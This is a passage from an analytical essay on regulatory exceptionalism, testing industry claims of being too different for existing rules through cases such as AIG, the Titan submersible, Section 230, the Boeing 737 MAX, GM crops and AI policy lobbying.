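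Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority. Three of them wrote *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011), which lists unregulated derivatives among several single-cause explanations they found too simple. Housing bubbles and bank failures also occurred in European countries with different rules. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. AIG is a complicated example because it also lost billions by lending out its insurance subsidiaries' securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, already oversaw the parent company and failed to prevent the losses.

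These are good reasons to doubt that the 2000 law caused the crisis, or that Born's questions would have led to rules that averted it. Credit default swaps were still a small business in 1998. But it takes much less evidence to refute the claim of difference, which was that contracts between experts could safely go without this kind of oversight. The government spent a fortune because it feared what AIG's unpaid contracts would do to others. In July 2010 Congress reversed the exclusion with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required clearing for many standardised swaps, reporting of trades, and capital and security deposits from dealers.

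The evidence suggests that the officials were mainly mistaken rather than self-serving. *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), uses government records to show that they opposed Born at a meeting in April 1998, before her release appeared. Their opposition looks like confidence in markets, and perhaps a dispute over jurisdiction. Greenspan and Levitt both acknowledged after the crash that leaving credit default swaps unregulated had contributed to it. The dealers had an obvious financial interest in the exclusion, but that doesn't prove they disbelieved their own argument. The officials' support is some evidence that informed people found it convincing.

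### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a five-person submersible called Titan. Most deep-diving craft have metal hulls shaped like spheres, which spread the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends.

Operators usually have such craft "classed", which means an independent body, such as the American Bureau of Shipping or the Norwegian-German firm DNV GL, checks the design, watches the construction and tests, and inspects the vessel afterwards. OceanGate explained why it had not done this in a blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). The company said innovation was by definition "outside of an already accepted system". It argued that classing a new design could take years because the standards did not exist, and that having to educate outsiders about each new idea before testing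 it was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also pointed to SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic, which relied on their own experts.

OceanGate also argued that class checks missed the main danger, since operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea. This may well be true of vessels in general, but most commercial vessels have already passed a structural inspection. Mechanical failures may be rare among them because inspectors have rejected the weak hulls, so their accident record is weak evidence about a new kind of hull that nobody has inspected.

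OceanGate offered its own monitoring system as a substitute for independent testing. Sensors picked up the sounds of breaking fibres and measured how the hull deformed, and the company said they would reveal damage "well before situations become life-threatening". It also said that class inspectors tested a hull's depth rating every three years, while Titan's sensors checked the hull on every dive. The system could have been a sensible addition to independent testing, but it could replace that testing only if the hull gave enough warning before it failed and somebody acted on the warning.

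Engineers had told OceanGate by then that its approach was dangerous. In January 2018 its director of marine operations objected to plans to test the hull at depth with people inside, and Stockton Rush, the chief executive, fired him. That March more than 20 people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that the "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The letter was written in the name of the Marine Technology Society (2018). The society never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft and phoned to complain.

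The letter's signatories agreed that OceanGate could get new technology approved by testing a prototype's performance, without following every existing standard. They asked only that DNV GL or the American Bureau of Shipping review and witness the tests. The FAA offers makers of unusual aircraft a similar arrangement. OceanGate could have accepted the signatories' request without giving up carbon fibre. Its 2019 post promised that a marine surveyor would witness a deep dive, but the Coast Guard later found that nobody independent had overseen Titan.

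Rush treated such advice as obstruction. In emails that Fortune (2023) quotes, the expedition organiser Rob McCallum urged him not to take customers down until the craft had been "classed, tested and proven". Rush replied that he was tired of people who "use a safety argument to stop innovation".

Rush soon had better evidence from the first hull than from any letter. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), an experienced submersible owner who joined a dive in April 2019 heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull and wrote to Rush that they suggested a defect there. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the dives to the Titanic. In May a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the carbon fibre. OceanGate told its customers it was postponing the expedition because of a problem with the support ship, and Rush dismissed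 the director of engineering.

OceanGate built a second hull and reached the Titanic with customers in 2021. After a dive on 15 July 2022, the readings from the hull changed, which investigators took as a sign that layers of carbon fibre had begun to separate. The sensors had worked as OceanGate said they would, but the company did not analyse the data properly or inspect the hull, and it left Titan outdoors through months of a Newfoundland winter. By 2023 it was so short of money that it asked employees to wait for their pay. It also had no director of engineering, who could have refused to approve a dive.

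On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded at a depth of 3,346 metres, killing Rush and the four people with him. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate had never checked whether the finished carbon fibre had the strength its designers assumed. The company therefore did not know how many dives the hull would survive.

The Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable and put most of the blame on OceanGate's engineering, maintenance and treatment of staff who raised concerns. It also faulted the government. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration never investigated the dismissed director's complaint, which he withdrew after OceanGate sued him. An email alerting the Coast Guard to the complaint never reached the intended officer.

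The investigators partly agreed with OceanGate that the existing rules were inadequate. Coast Guard rules for passenger submersibles adapted standards written for surface ships, and the main guidance dated from 1993. Certified passenger submersibles could go no deeper than 150 feet, because rescue divers could not reach them below that. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also found American rules and voluntary guidance insufficient. The Coast Guard's chief investigator, quoted in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), wanted both stronger oversight and "a pathway for innovation". These failings supported a request for better rules but did not justify diving with no outside check. The classing bodies were willing to assess new designs, as OceanGate's post admitted.

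Self-interest is much easier to show here than in the other cases, because OceanGate concealed things. It called its customers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules on carrying passengers. Its lawyer told a federal court that Titan was registered in the Bahamas, but the company had dropped that idea after learning that registration there required classing. An employee testified that Rush planned to stay in international waters to escape the Coast Guard, and that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if it ever challenged him. Yet Rush piloted the last dive himself, so he presumably did not expect the hull to fail. He seems to have believed in his design and also hidden the evidence against it. His belief did not protect the passengers, who decided to go without knowing what the company knew.

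### The internet and Section 230

People still disagree about whether the internet deserved the special treatment it received in the 1990s. In 1996 an American judge called it "a unique and wholly new medium of worldwide human communication". That year Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is generally not liable for what its users post. One of the law's stated aims was "to preserve the vibrant and competitive free market" on the internet. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the statute plainly exceptional because it protects websites that carry statements a newspaper could be sued for printing. In *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism*, he accepts that special treatment can be justified, but he wants lawmakers to explain what is different about the internet and why that calls for a different rule.

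Section 230's defenders can answer both questions. A newspaper editor chooses which letters to print, while a website may receive millions of posts that nobody at the company has read. If the site were liable for all of them, it would have to check each one before publishing it or refuse anything that might provoke a lawsuit. The old law also made it safer for a service not to moderate at all. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it did not review what appeared on its service. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's accusations against a brokerage, partly because Prodigy did try to remove offensive posts. Section 230 changed this by protecting sites that take material down in good faith.

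American sites that depend on their users' posts, reviews and videos grew enormously under Section 230. It is harder to say how much of that growth the law caused, since American companies also had a huge home market and plenty of investors. Copyright is a useful comparison because Section 230 does not cover it. Under a 1998 law, a site that hosts users' material can keep its protection from copyright claims only if, among other things, it removes infringing material after a complaint. YouTube grew under that rule. Some protection was probably essential, but it is less clear that sites needed it even after someone had told them about a harmful post. However, under a rule like the one for copyright, a cautious company may remove lawful posts whenever anyone complains.

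Kenneth Zeran's case shows the harm the broader protection can do. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, which had just killed 168 people, and gave Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received a flood of abuse and death threats. He asked the company to remove the posts, but more appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected America Online even after Zeran had complained. The company carried too many posts to have stopped the first one, but that does not explain why Zeran should have had no claim over the posts he had reported. The court did fear that liability after a complaint would lead services to delete too much.

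In *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*, Yaël Eisenstat and Nils Gilman argue more broadly that technology companies have weighed present harms against present benefits or future inventions, and so escaped rules that other industries accept. Eisenstat once ran Facebook's work on the integrity of political advertising. As an example, they quote Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who compared social media to cars, saying that cars kill people but create far more value than they destroy. Cars are among the most heavily regulated products in America, so his comparison supports regulating Instagram at least as well as leaving it alone.

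Treating the internet as different has also produced stricter rules for it. When a Texas website offered to let customers fire a real gun at animals by remote control, more than three dozen states banned the practice. Goldman complains that legislators never explained why it was worse than ordinary hunting. There may be a reason, perhaps that a distant shooter is more likely to wound an animal and leave it suffering, but legislators should have stated it.

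Courts have gradually narrowed Section 230 by asking what the website itself did. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com could be liable for requiring users to answer questions that might break housing discrimination law, because the company had written the questions. In 2021 the same court let the parents of two young men who died in a car crash sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed. Their complaint was about the product's design and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

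Recommendations are harder to classify because a user makes the content but the site chooses what to promote. The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. A year later, an appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a mother to sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In 2025, however, an appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 protected Facebook's methods of arranging and recommending users' posts, and the question was still unsettled at the start of 2026.

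The original claim about the internet was right that websites couldn't check every post in advance. Congress and the courts then gave websites more protection than that difference required, which may have been a mistake or may have been justified for the sake of open discussion. Large platforms now have a strong interest in keeping that protection. Eisenstat and Gilman give good reasons to distrust the companies' arguments, but these public statements don't show that the people making them believe otherwise in private.

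## How often does regulation turn out to be misplaced?

Supporters of regulation can cite steamboats and the Titan, and opponents can cite gene splicing. A few researchers have tried to avoid relying on hand-picked examples by collecting large numbers of cases. Some looked for regulatory false positives, meaning regulation of a danger that later proves absent or minor. Others compared the expected costs of rules, as estimated by officials, with the actual costs. The results are mostly reassuring for regulators, but some of the researchers drew stronger conclusions than their results support.

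### The search for false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious danger before science has proved it. Critics warn that this will produce many false positives. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most of them from just four works.

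A case had to meet two conditions to count as a genuine case of misplaced regulation. First, a regulator must have acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research was not enough. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the danger originally suspected. This evidence came from international scientific panels where possible, then from national bodies, and from journal articles if neither had reviewed the question.

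The full list is in Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The 88 cases divide as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
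| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were saccharin, southern corn leaf blight, swine flu and food irradiation. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting because it expected corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

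The swine flu case began in January 1976, when a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

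One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer. The minutes show that the advisory committee never properly discussed this option, although some members privately thought that waiting to distribute the vaccine would take too long. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. So what they call a regulatory false positive can be a reasonable decision that turned out to be unnecessary.

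Food irradiation is the only one of the four in which regulators held back a new technology. The process uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria in food. American regulators allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew permission for bacon in 1968 after a review found harm in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at low and moderate doses was safe to eat, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices two years later. Hansen and Tickner consider the withdrawal reasonable, but they classify the case as a false positive because regulators were slow to accept irradiation once there was good evidence that it was safe for consumers. They leave open whether it is safe for the workers who do it.

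### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied to the study in the same journal, *Risk Analysis*. He thought the project was an excellent idea but argued that its criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure to a chemical as a precaution, and he said the study treated such assumptions as true values. He said it also counted assumptions about children swallowing contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dangers of dioxin were real, and treated disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria could hide false positives even if there were many.

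Hansen and colleagues published a response in the same issue. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the list partly so that others could try. They still maintain that the literature contains few genuine false positives.

Cox's objection is strongest for the 32 undecided cases. Proving that something is harmless is very hard, and Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A needless rule could therefore stay in the undecided group for decades. If all 32 cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in every one, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the dangers will presumably prove real, but it shows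 how much the false-positive count depends on the undecided cases.

The study is better evidence about the critics' lists than about regulation. Those lists of needless scares included the hole in the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Even if Cox is right about several of the 28 dangers classed as real, such lists have often included real dangers.

But a case got onto the list only if somebody had called the regulation excessive, so 4 out of 88 is not an error rate for regulation in general. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that regulators failed to act on in time, but they did not count the false negatives. Their chapter belongs to a two-volume collection about late responses to early warnings. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*,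 only 5 of the collection's 34 case studies describe precautionary action. Editors chose those cases for their lessons, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each kind of mistake is.

### What rules were expected to cost

A rule can address a real danger and still be a mistake if it costs too much. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared cost forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total direct cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

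An earlier version of the paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules and gives more detail. It generally counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it. Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find cases. They had to leave out several rules that the experts remembered as clear examples of a bad forecast, because nobody had studied the actual cost of those rules in enough detail.

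The forecasts were too high partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply. Officials expected a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three. When the government planned to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, it did not expect carmakers to replace the one used in air conditioners with a compound that no factory could yet make commercially. Within a few years, most new American cars with air conditioning used that compound.

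The other main reason some rules cost less than expected is that they achieved less. Industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. When Harrington and colleagues looked at the cost of each unit of pollution removed, they found that the two main American agencies in their sample had overestimated it about as often as they had underestimated it. Under a rule requiring vehicle emissions tests, repairs cost slightly more than expected and reduced pollution much less than expected.

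Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, describes a study by Hart Hodges of industry's cost forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. This is a good reason to check such forecasts, but the sample is small, and Harrington and colleagues point out that some of the later figures in this work were themselves forecasts.

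Simpson also questions whether regulators' forecasts are biased at all. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million, so an official who forecasts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Regulatory costs may well follow this pattern, because a few rules turn out to be very expensive.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can mislead too. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and an official forecasts the average, 100. The forecast is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. Those ratios average one and a third, so an unbiased forecast looks a third too high.

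To avoid both problems, Simpson fitted a line relating forecasts to actual costs for 18 rules from four countries. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of one. The slope was 0.948 with a standard error of 0.084, so the data were consistent with unbiased forecasts. Individual forecasts were often badly wrong, though, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. Simpson warns against making too much of 18 rules chosen because their figures were available. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate bias.

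Later research has not settled the matter. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. They call the earlier finding of overestimated costs "largely suggestive", partly because the reviews behind it reused many of the same cases. Firms had complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA did not expect, but few of the studies established a rule's total cost.

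Fraas and colleagues also show that regulators can expect too little or too much from innovation. The EPA did not consider an iron-based filter for removing arsenic from drinking water because the filter was still at the pilot stage, yet many water suppliers later used it. The agency also expected producers to make far more ethanol from grasses and farm waste than they did, so fuel suppliers had to meet the renewable fuel requirement with other biofuels.

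These studies give some reason to doubt confident predictions that a rule will be ruinously expensive, but they provide much less evidence on whether regulation slows innovation. The forecasts that Harrington and colleagues checked covered direct costs, such as buying and running equipment, but not discouraged investment or delayed inventions. For a product that saves lives, delay could be the most harmful effect of regulation.

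### Deaths from delay

Beta blockers are the best-known example, and opponents of an "FDA for AI" cited them in 2026. The estimate of 10,000 American deaths a year comes from William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester who in the 1970s compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States. He calculated that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain, could save 10,000 lives a year if American doctors gave it to people who had survived a heart attack. A large international trial had reported promising results for the drug in 1975.

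Practolol itself is an awkward example of misplaced regulation. It damaged some patients' eyes and caused severe scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American patients largely escaped these injuries because the FDA had never approved the drug.

Stronger evidence for beta blockers came in April 1981 from a Norwegian trial of another one, timolol, in 1,884 heart attack survivors. In that trial, 152 patients on a placebo died, compared with 98 on timolol. The FDA approved timolol for this use that November. An American trial of propranolol, with 3,837 patients, then found a smaller benefit, with 7.2% of patients dying on the drug and 9.8% on a placebo.

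The estimated death toll depends on when the delay began. At 10,000 deaths a year, the total is about 60,000 if the delay began with the practolol trial in 1975, or about 6,000 if it began with the Norwegian results. The yearly figure is also uncertain. Saving 10,000 lives a year would mean treating about 170,000 new patients annually if the drug worked as well as it did in Norway, or about 385,000 if it worked as it did in the American trial.

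It is also hard to separate the FDA's role in the delay from that of doctors. Propranolol had been on sale in the United States for other heart conditions since the late 1960s, and doctors could legally prescribe it to heart attack survivors. Many eligible patients were still not getting a beta blocker in the 1990s, long after the FDA had approved the treatment. But companies could not advertise a use the FDA had not approved, and many doctors wait for its judgement. The delay probably caused deaths, perhaps thousands, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

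Faster approval also has risks. Since 1992 drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. On those figures the faster system was clearly worth having, although the estimate of harm covers only drugs that were withdrawn.

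The same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 were later withdrawn or received a prominent new warning or a safety alert. These problems were nearly twice as common among medicines approved close to a deadline, but less than half as common among those the FDA reviewed within 200 days. The FDA may finish sooner when the evidence is clearer, so this doesn't prove that fast reviews are safe, but it does suggest that rushing to finish a difficult review is more dangerous than finishing an easy one early.

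### Claims of difference

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chemicals, medicines, food, workplaces and the environment. None of it covers software, or any product that its maker can change overnight. The studies classify rules by whether the danger was real or by what compliance cost. None counts the claims that an industry was too different for other industries' safety rules, or gives the share of those claims that proved right.

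Even a complete list of false positives would not show how often industries are right to claim that they are too different for existing rules. A small drone can injure someone, so regulating it was not a false positive, yet the FAA agreed that requiring a cockpit pilot's licence was the wrong rule. Counting these claims would require recording which rule each industry objected to, what reason it gave, and whether that reason held up.

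## How can a self-serving claim be recognised?

NuScale stood to save money by putting fewer operators in its control room, but the NRC still concluded that six people could run the plant safely. The company's interest was a good reason to check its simulator results, but it didn't make them false. Rejecting every claim made by someone with an interest would rule out nearly all claims about safety rules, because rival firms, compliance consultants, and officials whose agencies would grow also have something to gain or lose.

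Motives are also hard to establish. OceanGate's emails became public only after five people had died, and the derivatives dealers may well have believed what they said. Comparing what a firm tells different audiences is easier. A company describes the same product to investors, patent examiners, customers, regulators and judges, and it may gain by stressing novelty to some and familiarity to others. If it tells one audience that a feature is new and important, and another that the same feature is old or trivial, it is misleading at least one of them. But statements that seem to conflict are often about different things.

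### Genetically modified crops

In the 1990s the American company Monsanto began selling soybeans that survived its weedkiller, Roundup. Its scientists had inserted a gene from a soil bacterium that lets the plant tolerate glyphosate, Roundup's active chemical. Monsanto patented the invention and made farmers promise not to replant seed from their harvest. To be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. American patents on genetically engineered organisms date from *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the Supreme Court allowed one on a bacterium with "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature".

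The industry stressed similarity when dealing with food regulators. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat foods from genetically modified plants much like other foods, because it knew of no evidence that they differed "in any meaningful or uniform way". Makers could consult the agency before selling such a food but did not have to. The next year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended comparing each new food with its conventional counterpart. If the two were "substantially equivalent", regulators could treat them alike. Monsanto measured the protein, oil, fibre and other components of its modified soybeans and found them much the same as in ordinary soybeans. It also fed the modified beans to several kinds of animal and found no harm.

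Critics accused the industry of contradicting itself by claiming that its seeds were too novel for farmers to replant but too ordinary to need special testing or a label. The industry's defence is that a patent examiner checks whether anyone has made the thing before, while a food regulator checks whether the change makes the food more dangerous. A single new gene can be enough to pass the patent test. A new bottle cap, similarly, can be patented without anyone having to retest the drink.

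This defence removes the contradiction, but only evidence about the soybeans can show that they were equivalent. Erik Millstone and two colleagues objected in *Nature* in 1999 that Monsanto had analysed beans grown without glyphosate, although farmers would spray theirs with it. Monsanto's scientists published an analysis of sprayed beans the same year and again found little difference. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the wider research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically modified crops were less safe than others. The critics had good reason to look for a problem, but the evidence so far supports the claim of sameness.

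### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had a strong incentive to present the 737 MAX as much the same as earlier 737s, because airlines wanted their pilots to move to it without expensive simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed that training, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

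The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The House report quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, the effect on certification and training might be greater "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function". The employees proposed telling outsiders that it was an addition to an existing system, while still calling it MCAS inside the company.

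In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. At the time, Boeing was extending the software to act at low speeds as well. Two of its pilots learned of the change that November and did not tell the FAA officials who decided what training airlines must give. The officials approved a course that pilots could take on a computer.

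MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed. Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year. The FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

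Boeing's case shows that a company can benefit from claiming its product is like earlier ones, as well as from claiming it is different. Much of what Boeing said was true, since the MAX shared most of its design with earlier 737s. But Boeing's two descriptions of MCAS, unlike Monsanto's statements, were about the same feature and the same question, how much pilots needed to know about it. Internal minutes like Boeing's seldom become public before a disaster or a lawsuit, so comparisons of AI companies' claims mostly have to rely on public statements.

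### Is existing law enough for AI?

Trade groups often oppose new AI laws by arguing that existing laws already cover the danger. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, did this in 2024, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed a disclosure rule for AI content in political advertisements. MediaPost's *Tech Group Blasts FCC's AI Disclosure Proposal* quotes NetChoice's argument that AI is already bound by "the same rules as any other technology or business practice". In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) told Connecticut legislators that the state's consumer protection and privacy statutes already dealt with AI's risks. That May, NetChoice (2026) testified against an Illinois chatbot bill, saying that AI systems were not "products" subject to strict liability, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they took care. It also said the state's fraud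 and negligence laws were enough.

Megan Garcia had already tried to use laws of this kind. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, and she sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, in Florida. Her claims included negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The company's motion to dismiss called its chatbots "novel technology" but relied on established legal principles. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all private tort claims, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, such as negligence.)

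In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. NetChoice and another trade group, Chamber of Progress, then supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. They described the decision as a ruling that AI output has no First Amendment protection, although the judge had not gone that far.

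NetChoice's positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the First Amendment is also existing law, and newspapers rely on it when people sue them. It was also reasonable to want a higher court to settle an open question quickly. But negligence law would do little for someone harmed by a chatbot's words if the Constitution blocked most such claims. A legislator who hears that negligence law is enough should therefore ask whether the speaker accepts that it covers what a chatbot writes. Garcia and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

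Banks have made a similar argument. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the leading American banks, told regulators in June that year that AI was "just another technology". It said new AI rules would be counterproductive, partly because the existing guidance on model risk was "flexible enough to cover risks related to AI". That guidance, SR 11-7, tells banks how to build, check and oversee their mathematical models. The institute later called for the guidance to be repealed, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, on the news site Risk.net.

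The institute may have found the guidance workable in 2021 and too burdensome later, for reasons unrelated to AI. It also acknowledged in 2021 that AI might have distinctive features. Even so, it opposed new rules by pointing to the existing framework, then asked regulators to remove an important part of that framework. Senior model risk executives at American banks disagreed with the call for repeal. They also have an interest, because the guidance gives their departments work, but they are well placed to know what it prevents.

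In October 2025 the American Bankers Association told the White House that existing standards addressed a full range of AI risks, and in the same letter asked for updated guidance on model risk, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. The letter answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) for examples of federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Because the request invited complaints about old rules, the number of complaints in the replies is weak evidence of how well those rules work.

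In another reply, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, openly argues both that existing laws already address most harms from AI and that many federal regulations are "structurally incompatible" with it. These claims are consistent as long as they concern different laws. For example, a ban on fraud works whether or not the fraudster uses AI, but a rule that pilots must hold a medical certificate makes no sense for software.

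The reconciliation fails for lending. ICLE counts discrimination law among the general statutes that it says make new AI rules unnecessary. One such law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. ICLE lists this duty as a mismatch because some machine-learning models don't produce clear reasons, and it argues that explanations do not directly ensure equal treatment. But a rejected applicant may need the reason to correct a mistake in her file. Relaxing the duty would also weaken one of the laws ICLE relies on to argue that new rules are unnecessary.

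### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

A change of position over time is weaker evidence of self-interest than conflicting claims made at the same time, because people learn. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency with the power to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke licences. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that he also proposed requiring models to pass specific safety tests before release and having independent experts audit them. Altman suggested requiring a licence for models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said he had future systems in mind, not existing models, and he wanted to spare small companies and open-source developers.

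Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Senator Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

The full exchange is less stark. Cruz had introduced the word "heavy-handed", and much of Altman's answer was about chips, data and infrastructure. Soon after, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works".

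Still, a licence that a developer needs before release is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed one. He explained his new caution by a general worry about government, not by a discovery about AI. OpenAI's findings about its own models supported his earlier proposal. In February 2025 it reported that they were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, which is close to one of the thresholds he had suggested for a licence. His audience had also changed, from a subcommittee whose chairman wanted safeguards to a committee whose chairman opposed them. He may have been sincere both times, but neither testimony is strong expert evidence on whether licences suit AI.

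By June 2026 OpenAI had taken a position somewhere between the two. Its proposed federal framework would require government evaluation before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluators could not block a model, and that developers could release it anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan also calls the framework's narrow idea of safety "defensible" and "convenient". It covers catastrophes such as biological attacks, but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, where most AI regulation now imposes its costs on companies.

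### Stricter rules for models, faster ones for drugs

Amodei wants stricter review of AI models and faster review of drugs that AI helps design. Both could benefit Anthropic, because strict review may burden smaller rivals more and drug companies are among its customers. Amodei argues that the two need different treatment because the main danger differs. He says AI models bring new risks quickly, and nobody has experience of handling them. With AI-designed drugs, he worries more that regulators won't keep up. He expects many more drug candidates, and expects them to be safer and more effective. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he thinks the extra candidates would overwhelm it.

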